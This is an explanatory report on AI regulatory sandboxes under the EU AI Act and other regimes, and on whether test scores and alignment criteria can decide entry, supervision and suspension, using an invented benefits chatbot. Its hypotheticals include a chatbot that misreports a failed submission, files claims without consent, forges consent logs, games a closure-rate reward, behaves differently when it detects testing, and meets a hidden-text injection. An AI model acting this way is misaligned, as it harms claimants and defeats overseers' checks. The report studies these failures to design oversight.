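# Regulatory sandboxes for AI systems and whether they can require measurable alignment criteria

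## What regulatory sandboxes are and what a measurable criterion is

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a regulator supervises the development or trial of a new product. A company applies, agrees a plan with the regulator, carries it out under supervision and leaves with a record of the results. Some schemes also give the company legal relief, meaning a waiver of a particular rule, a reduced penalty or a promise not to take enforcement action. Financial regulators created the first sandboxes, for payment services and similar products. Data protection authorities followed, and EU law now requires every member state to offer a sandbox for artificial intelligence.

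Supervision in regulatory sandboxes relies mostly on discussion and judgement. Developers and regulators can also test an AI system and score it, so a regulator could in principle require a certain score to enter, stay in or leave a sandbox. Whether that would work depends on what sandboxes can legally demand and on how informative the scores are, especially when they measure a system's tendency to keep to the aims and limits people have set for it.

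### The definition in EU law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed legal definition. Article 3, point 55, defines an AI regulatory sandbox as "a controlled framework set up by a competent ..." in which providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system for a limited time. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The competent authority is the public body that runs or supervises the sandbox.

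The provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan, which governs the whole trial. Under the definition in point 54, the plan covers objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. It may include real-world testing, which means trying the product on real users or in real conditions before it goes on the market. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the participants did, found and learned.

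The EU definition of a sandbox does not mention legal relief, although many general descriptions treat it as essential. In *From Blueprint to Reality*, a study of the AI Act's sandboxes, Genicot (2024) finds no explicit power in the Act to waive its requirements. Instead, the Act protects participants from administrative fines if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Legal relief is therefore best seen as a common but not a defining feature of sandboxes.

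### Four things that resemble a sandbox

A technical sandbox is a computing environment for testing an AI system, with or without a regulator. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a regulatory sandbox because many European projects are called "AI sandboxes" although no authority is involved. The paper also describes how a regulatory sandbox can include technical testing. In a core sandbox, the company receives legal guidance, which the regulator's own staff can provide. An extended sandbox adds structured tests of accuracy, bias, robustness and cybersecurity, which require the regulator to have technical experts, in-house or under contract. A measured condition requires either an extended sandbox or test results supplied by the company.

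An innovation help desk answers questions. The amended text in *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires the Commission to build a single online interface where companies can ask for non-binding guidance on whether a product conforms. A company that uses it does not agree on a plan, go through a supervised trial or receive an exit report.

Test facilities supply equipment, data or physical sites. The EU funds a network of them, the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing. Genicot reviewed the AI sandboxes that data protection authorities had set up before the AI Act and found that none provided technical infrastructure. He also warned of conflicts of interest if the roles of regulator and technical service provider are not kept separate. The Commission nonetheless encourages authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer participants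 to it, in recital 18 of the EU's detailed rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026 (reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487*, 2026).

Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements. High-risk systems fall into the categories subject to the Act's strictest product rules, such as systems that screen job applicants or evaluate eligibility for public benefits. The provider usually carries out the assessment itself, but in some cases an independent organisation called a notified body does. A sandbox comes before this assessment. Under Recital 20 of the November regulation, exit from a sandbox does not count as approval to sell the system. Exit also creates no presumption that the system complies.

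### From finance to data protection to AI

Regulators were using sandboxes before they called them that. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telecommunications firms pilot mobile money under relaxed rules, watched the results, and issued formal guidelines on electronic money five years later. The term comes from computing, where a sandbox is an isolated environment in which code can run without damaging other systems.

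The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, used the word "sandbox" for a scheme that let firms try new products under supervision with temporary relief from some requirements. It published the design in November 2015 and opened the scheme in 2016, which is why accounts differ on the starting year. Singapore, Australia and Bahrain soon copied the model. By the early 2020s, according to Buscemi and colleagues, more than 70 jurisdictions had a regulatory sandbox, though this spread does not show how well the financial schemes worked.

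Data protection authorities in the UK, Norway and France then adapted the idea, often for products that used AI. A financial regulator can excuse a small firm from a licensing rule, but EU data protection law gives authorities no comparable power to suspend its obligations, so these sandboxes mainly offered participants close dialogue about how to comply. For this reason, the French authority called its scheme a "sandbox", without the adjective "regulatory".

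*AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, traces AI sandboxes in EU legislation to the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. These sandboxes resemble the data protection schemes more than the financial ones, because most AI products need no licence that a regulator could waive.

### The main regimes

Each EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Act's original deadline by a year.

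The UK government consulted on a cross-economy scheme in *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from its technology department, DSIT. In May 2026 it announced a Regulating for Growth Bill to create the sandbox powers, according to *New regulatory sandbox powers* by Privacy Laws & Business.

In the United States, individual states run the schemes. Since 2024, Utah has offered companies agreements that can reduce penalties or give them time to correct a breach. A Texas law in force since January 2026 allows trials of up to 36 months.

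Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, launched in 2025, pairs companies that deploy generative AI with specialist testing firms. It focuses more on testing than on waivers, which makes it similar to a technical sandbox.

Europe also has a new common framework for regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, including those for AI. The Commission proposed it in September 2026, and Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the text on 4 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), it is a non-binding recommendation that calls for clear conditions of participation and procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm.

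### The five parts of a measurable criterion

A measurable criterion states a property, a metric, test conditions, a pass mark (the value that the result must reach) and a consequence for missing it. "The system must be accurate" is a requirement but not yet a measurable criterion. The following example uses invented numbers for a chatbot that advises people on public benefits.

| Part | Example for the benefits chatbot |
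|---|---|
| Property | Correct advice on whether a person qualifies for housing support |
| Metric | Share of answers that agree with an experienced caseworker's decision on the same facts |
| Test conditions | 1,000 past enquiries that the developer has never seen, in the languages claimants use, put to the exact version that the public will use |
| Pass mark | 95 percent |
| Consequence | Below 95 percent, the trial stays with volunteers and does not open to the public |

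Each part can go wrong separately. A score of 95 percent on 1,000 enquiries leaves 50 errors, and the score doesn't show what kind they are. If nearly all 50 consist of telling eligible people that they do not qualify, the chatbot does more harm than one that makes the same number of errors in both directions. An authority that cares about this would need a second metric that counts only these errors. Test conditions matter just as much, because short questions in fluent English will produce a better score than the long, muddled messages that people in difficulty often write.

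Chance also affects the measured score. A score of 95 percent has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way with 1,000 enquiries, and over four points with 100. The criterion must specify whether the measured score has to reach the pass mark or the whole margin has to lie above it. Under the stricter rule, the chatbot would need a little over 96 percent on the 1,000 enquiries.

The consequence is the part most easily left out. Without it, the authority may weigh the score or ignore it. The EU definition of a sandbox plan has room for all five parts under "methodology" and "requirements", but a plan with no number in it would also satisfy the definition. The British proposal comes closer to attaching a consequence to a threshold. According to the law firm RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, every participant would hold a licence that defines risk thresholds and monitoring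 duties, and the Lab could suspend a pilot at once if the company breached its conditions. What the thresholds would measure remains open.

### Product safety and alignment

The housing example concerns product safety, meaning whether the system works well enough for its purpose without harming people. The properties usually measured are accuracy, robustness (performance that holds up under unusual or hostile inputs) and the absence of unfair bias. An alignment criterion is a measurable criterion for whether a system pursues the aims and respects the limits set for it. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 defines 68 terms, but alignment is not one of them. The closest legal concept is "intended purpose", which includes the conditions of use that the provider has specified.

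The benefits chatbot could fail on three alignment properties: honesty, staying within instructions, and not gaming its task. It is dishonest if it reports that it has submitted a claim when its own log records that the submission failed. It exceeds its instructions if it files a claim without the person's consent after the agency has limited it to giving advice. The third failure could arise if the agency rewards the developer for the share of enquiries that close without a human caseworker, and the developer trains the chatbot to raise that share. The chatbot may then learn to discourage people from asking for a caseworker. Researchers call this gaming the task because the score improves while the service gets worse.

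An accuracy test may miss all of these failures, since a chatbot can exceed its authority while giving correct advice. A chatbot that follows every instruction can also give wrong advice because the agency loaded last year's rules.

The two kinds of property overlap. If a claimant uploads a letter containing hidden text that directs the chatbot to disclose another person's records, resisting that instruction is a matter of both robustness, since the input is hostile, and respecting limits. Similarly, if the chatbot wrongly tells someone not to apply, an accuracy test will count the error whatever its source. Better documents will fix the error if the chatbot lacked the relevant rule, but they will do little if the training reward for closing enquiries produced the answer, in which case the developer has to change the reward. To tell these cases apart, a tester must vary the circumstances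 as well as check answers against a key, for example by running the same enquiries on versions trained with and without the reward.

Such comparisons get harder as models improve. Many chatbots run on a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. A product that uses one of the most capable models of its time is a frontier system. A developer who builds a chatbot on another company's model inherits behaviour produced by that company's training. Capable models may also show evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that a test is under way, and may behave differently because of it. An authority that relies on an alignment score therefore has to consider whether the model will behave the same way in ordinary use.

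### Where a criterion can take effect

A criterion can take effect at four points in a trial. At entry, it filters applicants. A chatbot that scores below, say, 80 percent on sample enquiries is refused a place. This protects the public with little effort, but it fits poorly with schemes that exist partly to help unfinished products. Marcelin, drawing on work by Novelli and colleagues, notes that systems in early development need different support from those near completion. The EU's selection rules are based mainly on innovation, regulatory difficulty and the potential for learning.

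A pass mark seems most natural at the next opportunity, when a trial widens from simulated enquiries to volunteers, or from volunteers to everyone who uses one benefits office. The authority already knows the product, few people have relied on it yet, and failure means more work at the current stage rather than expulsion from the sandbox.

A criterion for suspension has to be measured during the trial, and because live enquiries have no predetermined correct answers, caseworkers would have to re-check a random sample. If they re-check 200 answers a week, a chatbot whose true accuracy is 96 percent will score below 95 percent roughly one week in six by chance. A sensible suspension rule would therefore use a lower pass mark than the rule for widening the trial, or act only after several bad weeks. It would also need an exception for single grave events, such as the disclosure of someone's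 records, so that authorities could act without waiting for an average. Under Article 57(11), EU authorities can suspend a trial temporarily or permanently if no effective mitigation of a significant risk is possible, but the provision contains no numerical trigger.

A measurable criterion could determine what a company receives when it leaves the sandbox. On request, the authority must give written proof of the activities "successfully carried out" there, but Article 57 does not define success. The authority and the provider could therefore agree on a pass mark in the sandbox plan. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the proof and the exit report positively into account, so a good result can shorten the conformity assessment. The effect would be limited, however, because participation is voluntary and exit is not an approval. A company that misses the mark may still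 take its chatbot to market by the ordinary route if it can show that the product complies.

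## How applicants are chosen and whether a test score can decide entry

The AI Act requires the Commission to write common eligibility and selection criteria for AI sandboxes across the Union (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 58*, as amended). The Commission published a first draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), for comment in December 2025. The recitals of the final November 2026 regulation, which Europalov reproduces, give the reasons for the binding articles and guide their interpretation but create no obligations themselves.

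### Who may apply

Under Article 3 of the draft, any public or private provider or prospective provider could apply by filling in a form about itself and its project. The application had to meet two conditions, neither of which concerned how well the AI system worked. It had to come from the provider, or from an authorised representative if the provider had no office in the Union, and the system could not already be on the market or in use unless the provider was going to modify it substantially.

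The benefits chatbot would meet the second condition at any time before its launch. If the agency were already using it, the developer could still apply with a new version, provided the change affected the chatbot's compliance or altered its intended purpose. The developer could also apply together with the agency, because the draft allowed partnerships with deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work.

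Access is just as open under final recital 6. Any provider within the scope of the AI Act should be able to apply and take part if it meets the conditions and procedures "established in this Regulation". FARI (2025), a Brussels institute for AI research, discusses this openness alongside one of the sandboxes' main aims, helping participants with their compliance obligations. Because those obligations fall mainly on high-risk systems, a company with a low-risk product may be able to apply but give the authority little to examine.

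Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, take part free of charge, except that the authority can recover exceptional costs if it has warned them in advance. The final recitals extend this to public bodies, such as the benefits agency. Other participants may have to pay a fee equal to the authority's actual costs. The draft would also have charged a participation fee to every company without an office or branch in the Union. The final recitals do not mention this fee and instead state that costs should be non-discriminatory.

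### The five selection criteria

The authority then chooses among the eligible applicants. The draft required it to consider at least five criteria, which recital 14 of the final version describes in more detail.

| Criterion | Draft Article 3, December 2025 | Final recital 14, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Specific regulatory and other practical challenges | Gives examples: no testing environment, an unclear legal requirement, or difficulty in meeting one |
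| Regulatory learning | How much regulators would learn, how widely it would apply, and the benefit to the sector | Adds knowledge about the technology and wider uptake of AI in the sector |
| Public benefit | Contribution to the public interest, societal benefit and Union policy | Adds competitiveness, including benefit to Europe's AI industry |
| Maturity | Maturity and economic viability of the proposal | Maturity only, weighed against the authority's capacity and the other criteria |
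| Innovation | Innovative character of the AI system | Novel technology or a novel use, and also new ways to comply, protect rights or improve safety |

None of the five criteria is a measured safety score. Authorities weigh them together, and neither the draft article nor the final recital assigns weights or sets a minimum for any of them. The criteria favour projects that raise useful legal questions over products that already work well. For example, a mediocre chatbot with a legal problem that many public agencies share could be chosen over an excellent one whose legal position is clear. The FCA's entry criteria for financial firms similarly emphasise need, innovation and benefit to consumers.

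Small firms get priority, but only if they meet the eligibility and selection criteria and have a registered office or branch in the Union. If the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sets up a sandbox at Union level, it should give the same priority to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category but are still fairly small.

Authorities may also favour particular sectors. The draft let them choose these sectors annually, while final recital 17 lets them do so "periodically", so a choice could last longer or shorter than a year. Either way, the authority must keep the sandbox accessible to applicants from the whole country.

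### The decision and the right of appeal

The draft gave authorities three months to tell applicants the outcome. Article 58, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same limit, so the deadline does not depend on the Commission's detailed rules.

According to recital 15 of the final text, applicants can appeal a finding that they are ineligible or the result of the selection. The procedure should give them a hearing and access to their file, and the authority must explain its decision. The draft granted a right of appeal under national procedures but did not spell out these guarantees.

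The time limit and the appeal would both make a scored entry test harder to run. The authority would have three months to devise a test for a product it has never seen, carry it out and weigh the result along with everything else. A rejected applicant could then argue that the questions did not resemble what real claimants ask. If access to the file included the questions themselves, the authority could hardly reuse them for the next applicant. However, a score would make it easier to give reasons, because "your chatbot gave wrong advice in 31 of 100 cases" is easier to check than "your proposal lacked maturity".

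### What the EDPS and other commentators asked for

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, and it may set up an AI sandbox for them. Its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, issued on 6 March 2026, include several recommendations on selecting applicants.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wanted authorities to consider a project's objectives and the scope of its activities when choosing participants. The draft covered these only in the sandbox plan, which the parties agree on after selection, so an authority might admit a company and then discover that the project did not fit its priorities or resources. The EDPS also wanted authorities to consider from the start whether a project would need to involve other regulators, such as a data protection authority.

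The EDPS's sharpest criticism concerned the economic viability criterion. It said that authorities might find this "complex or even impossible" to assess, and noted that the AI Act contains no such criterion. If the Commission kept it, the EDPS wanted the rules to give clear and objective measures, such as specific performance indicators. This was its only request for numbers in the comments on selection, and it concerned a project's business prospects; the EDPS did not propose a safety score.

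Recital 14 of the final text no longer mentions economic viability. Its selection criteria also do not include objectives, scope or the need for other regulators, although under recital 11, authorities should involve other regulators once a project touches on their responsibilities.

The EDPS also suggested creating sandboxes for a particular technology, as well as for a sector. Its example was large language models, which produce false statements and biased answers for much the same reasons in a hospital and a bank. A sandbox limited to one sector might show these problems without revealing their cause. The final recitals mention only sector-specific sandboxes. The suggestion matters for entry scores because an authority can compare applicants on one test only if their products do roughly the same thing.

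Other commentators focused on what regulators would learn. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that works on AI adoption, called for clear selection criteria and for priority to highly novel systems. A policy note by CybeRights (2026), a project at the University of Florence, treats failure cases as central to the evidence that sandboxes should produce. A general pass mark at entry would conflict with both aims, because highly novel systems are the least likely to have an established test, and a pass mark would exclude some of the systems whose failures regulators could learn the most from.

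### Whether the rules leave room for a score

The draft required authorities to consider "at least" the five criteria, so they could add others. Under recital 14 of the final version, any criterion they add should be "reasonable, proportionate and duly justified" given national priorities and the sandbox's context and objectives. The authority must also consider the aims of broad and equal access and common criteria across the Union.

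A safety score could fit this wording, since protecting the people on whom a company tries out its product is a reasonable objective, and an authority could justify a test by the risks of the particular trial. But a pass mark is harder to fit, because it excludes everyone below it and so works like an eligibility condition. An authority weighs selection criteria against one another, so strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Recital 14 provides for additional selection criteria but does not mention additional eligibility conditions, and recital 6 ties access to the conditions in the regulation itself. An authority therefore takes less legal risk if it treats a score as one consideration among several than if it rejects every applicant who scores below 80 percent. No court has ruled on the point, and a judge might accept a narrow cut-off if there is a strong safety reason for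 it.

Test results could also help an applicant meet the innovation criterion. Under the final recital, a system's innovative character may arise from new measures for legal compliance, stronger safeguards for fundamental rights or "improved safety performance". The draft recital had mentioned only novel technology and novel applications. A developer could now submit test results to show that its chatbot is safer than existing ones. This compares the chatbot with the state of the art and does not need a pass mark. A chatbot that gives correct advice in 90 percent of cases in a language where its competitors reach 70 percent could therefore count as much more innovative than one that reaches 98 percent by familiar methods.

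A further obstacle for an authority acting alone is final recital 13, under which authorities should apply common criteria and the templates of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives. They may adapt a template only where strictly necessary and justified, and the change should not add to the administrative burden. Under the draft, they were only asked to take the templates into account. The Board can revise the templates in light of experience. If it added a basic safety check, the same check would apply everywhere, and the objection about differing national rules would largely disappear.

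A common check would also address the possibility, raised by Marcelin, that companies will choose less stringent sandboxes. If one country required a score and its neighbours did not, weak applicants could apply in a neighbouring country. The strict authority would have a safer group of participants, but people in other countries would be exposed to the weak products instead.

### What an entry score would achieve

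The best reason to require an entry score is that it can protect people who take part in a trial. Someone who asks a chatbot about housing support may lose a month's rent if the answer is wrong, and may have no way to judge the answer. Article 57(11), as reproduced in *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development and testing. An authority that tests the chatbot before anyone relies on it can find such risks in time to prevent harm. This argument applies only to trials that involve real people. Many projects begin with documents, historical data or simulated users, and a system that scores poorly at that stage does not endanger anyone.

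Entry scores could also help authorities ration places. Recital 14 lets them consider their own capacity, and a small team can supervise only a few trials at once. But scores for different kinds of systems have no common scale, even if a number seems fairer than an official's impression of a proposal. A general AI sandbox might receive applications for a benefits chatbot, a tool that ranks job applicants and software that reads X-rays, and 90 percent for one would not necessarily be better than 85 percent for another.

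Even among similar products, a short test would sort applicants poorly. Suppose an authority requires chatbots to answer at least 80 of 100 sample enquiries correctly. A chatbot whose true accuracy is 82 percent would fail about one time in four by chance, while one whose true accuracy is 78 percent would pass more than one time in three. A longer test would make fewer such mistakes, but someone would have to write the extra questions and establish the correct answers.

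Requiring a test score for entry would cost start-ups more than large companies. A large company can probably submit results from its own test department, but a start-up with six employees may have to pay a testing firm before it knows whether it will get a place. That expense would reduce the benefit of free participation. According to The Brussels Times, the member states also agreed in December 2026 that governments should keep administrative burdens low for authorities and innovators, which weighs against such a requirement.

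A more basic objection to requiring test results for entry is that many applicants come to a sandbox because they lack evidence. Final recital 14 counts the absence of a testing environment as a reason to need a place, so an authority that demanded test results from such an applicant would exclude it for the same reason it was a good candidate. Legal uncertainty creates the same problem, because a developer who does not know what accuracy the law requires of a benefits chatbot cannot sensibly aim for it before entry. Spain set up its sandbox, under BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), so that companies could try out compliance with the AI Act while the Act was still a proposal, which would have been pointless if they had needed to prove compliance to enter.

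Some of these objections weaken if the authority runs the test itself or pays for it, because a small firm could then get the evidence it lacks. But the authority would already be doing part of the sandbox's work, and it is hard to see why the firm should be outside the sandbox during the test.

### Which uses survive

These objections rule out a single pass mark for all applicants. They also rule out ranking applicants by score, except perhaps in a call for one type of product, where every applicant can take the same test. Even then, the authority should treat small differences in score as ties.

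Letting applicants submit test results voluntarily is easier to defend than requiring them. An applicant with test data can submit it as evidence of maturity or innovation, along with the test conditions, and the authority can give it whatever weight it deserves. Applicants without data can still be admitted if their legal question is strong enough. Large companies will have more data to submit, so the authority would have to take care not to treat a missing score as a bad one.

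The strongest case is for a minimum safety check before real people use a product. Suppose the developer of the benefits chatbot wants to start with 200 volunteers whose records the chatbot can open. The authority could require 300 simulated attempts to make it disclose another person's records, with no successes allowed. A chatbot that discloses a record in one attempt out of 100 would pass this check only about 5 percent of the time, but one that does so in one attempt out of 1,000 would pass about 74 percent of the time. The check would therefore catch most frequent faults but miss many rare ones, so the authority would still have to keep the first trial small. The figures also assume that the simulated attempts are as varied and clever as real ones, which is difficult to achieve.

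The same design can serve as an alignment criterion. The authority could run 300 simulated cases in which the claimant has not agreed to an application, and require that the chatbot file none. The result is easy to count because each filed application leaves a record. The result would be weaker evidence if the model could tell that the claimants were simulated.

Such a check meets recital 14's wording better than a general score does. It is proportionate because it applies only to applicants who propose to expose people to a risk, and the authority can justify it by naming that risk. It also requires much less than full compliance, so it does not duplicate the conformity assessment. The authority could even admit the company first and require a pass only before any contact with volunteers, provided that it explains this condition before the company enters, as it should for all terms of participation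 under recital 8. A company that failed could continue with simulated users and try again. This would avoid the doubt about extra eligibility conditions. It would also make the check part of participation, which is normally free for small firms.

The authority can still refuse entry in a narrow case, where a company wants only a trial with real users, has no evidence that the product is safe enough for one, and declines to start with simulations. It can then reject the proposal as immature under the ordinary criteria.

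Authorities can use a pilot project to test a safety check before they rely on it. Final recital 6 encourages pilot projects even before a country has formally designated its authority. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre for digitalisation, reports on one in which the Federal Network Agency, the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse tested the conditions for running an AI sandbox. An authority could run the safety check on every pilot participant without acting on the results, then see how many companies the check would have held back and whether those were the ones whose trials later had problems.

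## How a sandbox trial is planned, supervised and stopped

Once an authority has chosen an applicant, the two draw up the sandbox plan together. The AI Act leaves the plan's contents fairly open, but the European Commission's draft of December 2025 required at least seven elements. The right-hand column shows how a plan for the benefits chatbot could cover them.

| Element in the draft | Possible entry for the benefits chatbot |
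|---|---|
| The applicant and the system | The developer, the agency that will use the chatbot, and the exact version on trial |
| Timeline with an end date | Three months with past enquiries, then six months with volunteers |
| Objectives and scope | Find out whether the chatbot advises correctly on housing support; no other benefits |
| Legal requirements under examination | Accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping |
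| Use of personal data | Yes, so the data protection authority takes part |
| Safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents, where the risks call for them | Who can switch the chatbot off, whom they inform and how quickly |
| Plan for real-world testing, if any | Volunteers at one benefits office |

The list does not mention metrics or pass marks, although the objectives, safeguards and real-world testing plan could each contain them. Recital 19 of the final regulation, which Europalov reproduces, describes the plan more broadly, as one that should address the participant's needs and set out objectives, safeguards and the support that the authority and others will give.

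An authority that wants a pass mark should ask for it before signing the plan, when it can still refuse a plan without one. Under the draft, the plan could change during the trial only if both sides agreed, so the developer could block a pass mark proposed later. The plan should also describe how the authority will choose the test questions, but leave out the questions themselves because the developer reads the plan.

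The draft set no maximum length for a trial, but the length had to be proportionate to the authority's capacity, the number of legal requirements under examination and the complexity of the project. The two sides could agree on an extension no later than 30 days before the planned end.

### Checking controls and running tests

The authority supervises the trial, but the Act does not require the authority's staff to test the product. Under the draft, authorities would keep secure records of each trial and could ask participants for more information. Buscemi and colleagues propose a more detailed division of labour that splits a sandbox project into 29 activities. This is their own interpretation of the Act, written before official technical guidelines or harmonised standards existed, and authorities do not have to follow it.

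Two of the activities come before the application: running a help desk and giving companies a questionnaire about their system's risk category. Two more cover selection, and four prepare the trial, including the plan and the appointment of technical experts. Twelve take place during participation. Two deal with exit, two deal with follow-up, and the last five connect the sandbox to EU testing facilities and computing centres.

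Six of the twelve participation activities concern controls, meaning the safeguards and procedures the company should have in place. The authority checks these by reading documents and inspecting processes. For the benefits chatbot, officials might ask for the developer's procedure for updating the system when housing rules change, and point out what the procedure is missing.

The other six concern tests. Technical experts, usually from outside the authority, agree with the company on what to test, choose the methods and set up the test environment. They then run the tests or guide the company in running them, and report the results. In the same example, they would ask the chatbot about the new housing rules and count the correct answers. A developer with a good update procedure can still do badly on this test if someone forgot to follow the procedure last month.

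This split suits an authority that employs more lawyers than engineers, but it omits steps that a measured condition would need. None of the 29 activities is devoted to setting a pass mark, and none covers suspending a trial. The proposal also leaves the paperwork for real-world testing to the exit phase, whereas Article 57(5), in *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, makes any real-world testing plan part of the sandbox plan. A company that followed the proposal might have to renegotiate its plan late in the trial.

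Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the lifecycle with two invented companies. The first makes emotion-recognition software that clients use in recruitment. It receives three months of legal guidance and then runs a six-month live pilot. A real authority would first have to decide whether the software is legal, because the Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban may well cover job applicants. The second makes street cameras and goes through three rounds of testing in six months, followed by a large simulation in the eighth month. Neither product does badly enough for anyone to consider stopping the trial, so the examples offer little guidance on when to stop one.

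### Reusing personal data

The best test material for the benefits chatbot is the agency's archive of past enquiries, which contains names, incomes and health details. The agency collected this to decide claims, and data protection law restricts its use for anything else. Article 59 of the AI Act makes a limited exception for sandboxes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) summarises the main conditions: the project must serve the public interest, and the provider must need the data, keep it secure, not share it externally and delete it after use.

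The article as adopted in 2024 is narrower than that summary suggests. The system must safeguard a substantial public interest in one of several listed areas, such as health, energy, transport safety or the quality of public services. The benefits chatbot fits the last of these, but a shopping assistant would fit none. The provider must also need the data to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate. The developer could probably show that such data is inadequate for an accuracy test, because real claimants write in ways that testers do not think of. This would be harder to show for a test of whether the chatbot files applications without consent, because simulated claimants may work just as well.

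The provider must also process the data in an isolated environment, keep logs and watch for risks to the people concerned. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect them. Read literally, this excludes even decisions in their favour. If a test suggested that the agency had wrongly refused someone housing support in 2024, the agency could not reopen the case based on the sandbox result alone.

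The data protection authority must be involved in any sandbox project that uses personal data, and it supervises that part of the work. The developer may therefore need to satisfy two authorities before testing starts. Article 59 covers only data already collected for another purpose. Text that volunteers type into the chatbot during a live trial is new data, so the developer needs an ordinary legal basis for using it.

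### Testing on real people

A trial with volunteers needs specific authorisation. Under Article 58 as adopted in 2024, the authority must agree with the sandbox participant on the terms and safeguards of real-world testing. Article 76 also requires the authority to check the trial against the conditions in Article 60, which legislators wrote for tests outside sandboxes. Outside a sandbox, a test can count as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, unless national law rules this out.

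Article 60 limits a test to six months, which can be extended by six more. Participants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time and have their data deleted. Qualified staff must oversee the test. In a sandbox, the authority may waive the time limit and the separate condition on protecting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The second waiver is surprising because many benefit claimants belong to those groups.

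Before a claimant consents to the test, Article 61 requires the provider to explain the test's purpose and duration, any likely inconvenience and the right to refuse. A claimant whose rent depends on the agency may still feel that refusing is unwise. The plan could reduce this pressure by having someone other than the claimant's caseworker invite them to take part.

Article 60 also requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. This is easy when a recruiter can look again at job applications the system has ranked, but difficult when the system gives advice. A claimant who is told she doesn't qualify may not apply, and may lose a month's support before anyone notices. The agency could solve this by promising to treat the date of the first enquiry as the date of the claim.

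The July 2026 amendment extended the real-world testing rules and added Article 60a. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. For some products with their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft, recital 21 of the final text allows sandbox testing of high-risk AI only to the extent that the law for that sector has incorporated the AI Act's requirements.

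The provider must report any serious incident, which includes death, serious harm to health or property, and a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under the 2024 text, the general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also mitigate the problem immediately or suspend the test. One wrong answer about housing support would probably not count as a serious incident, and 50 might not either, so the plan needs its own lower threshold for action.

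### The power to suspend a trial

Under Article 57(11), an authority can suspend a trial when a significant risk can't be effectively mitigated, and it must inform the AI Office if it does. If the chatbot keeps giving wrong advice to people with joint tenancies, the developer can block that topic and send those claimants to a caseworker, and the trial can continue. If errors appear across all topics and nobody can find the cause, blocking one topic won't contain them, and suspension may be justified.

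The wording leaves some doubt about whether mitigation must be impossible before the authority can pause testing, or only before it can end the company's participation. The December 2025 draft applied the condition to both. It let authorities treat mitigation as impossible if the conditions and "parameters" in the sandbox plan were breached, if there was a significant risk of the kind described in Article 57(11), or if the participant made a reasoned request.

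The ground for suspension based on parameters is the most useful one for a numerical rule. If the plan set a minimum accuracy as a parameter, the authority could suspend the trial when accuracy fell below it, without first proving a significant risk. But this wording comes from the draft, and only the binding articles of the November 2026 regulation can give an authority such a ground. The plan can avoid this problem by requiring the developer to stop the trial. The developer has agreed to the plan and must already suspend a test after a serious incident that it cannot mitigate.

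### A stopping rule with numbers

For the six months at the benefits office, the plan could contain the following invented rule.

- Each week the authority draws 200 answers at random from the chatbot's log, and caseworkers re-check them.
- If fewer than 92 percent are correct, the developer switches the chatbot off by the end of the next working day and caseworkers take over its enquiries.
- If the chatbot files even one application without recorded consent, the developer switches it off immediately.
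- If the caseworkers have not checked all 200 answers by the end of the following week, the chatbot goes off until they catch up.
- The trial resumes once the developer has found the cause of the problem and the chatbot has scored at least 95 percent on 1,000 new enquiries. A second stop for low accuracy ends the trial.

If the trial stops whenever measured weekly accuracy falls below 92 percent, chance alone will seldom stop it. A chatbot with a true accuracy of 96 percent would score below 92 percent in about 0.3 percent of weeks, so it would have roughly an 8 percent chance of an unnecessary stop in 26 weeks. If true accuracy dropped to 90 percent, the rule would have about a 79 percent chance of stopping the trial in the first week and about a 96 percent chance of stopping it within two weeks. If true accuracy dropped only to 94 percent, the first stop would take more than ten weeks on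 average, so the authority might want a second check on the combined results of several weeks.

The consent rule is an alignment criterion that the agency can check without sampling, by comparing every application with its consent records. Those records must come from the agency's own system, because a chatbot that files applications without permission might also log permission that nobody gave. The rule doesn't cover misconduct that this comparison can't detect, such as talking claimants out of asking for a caseworker.

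Without the requirement to check all 200 answers, a busy office could let the checks lapse, and the trial would continue with nobody measuring anything. The requirement also gives the agency a reason to budget for the caseworkers' time before the trial begins.

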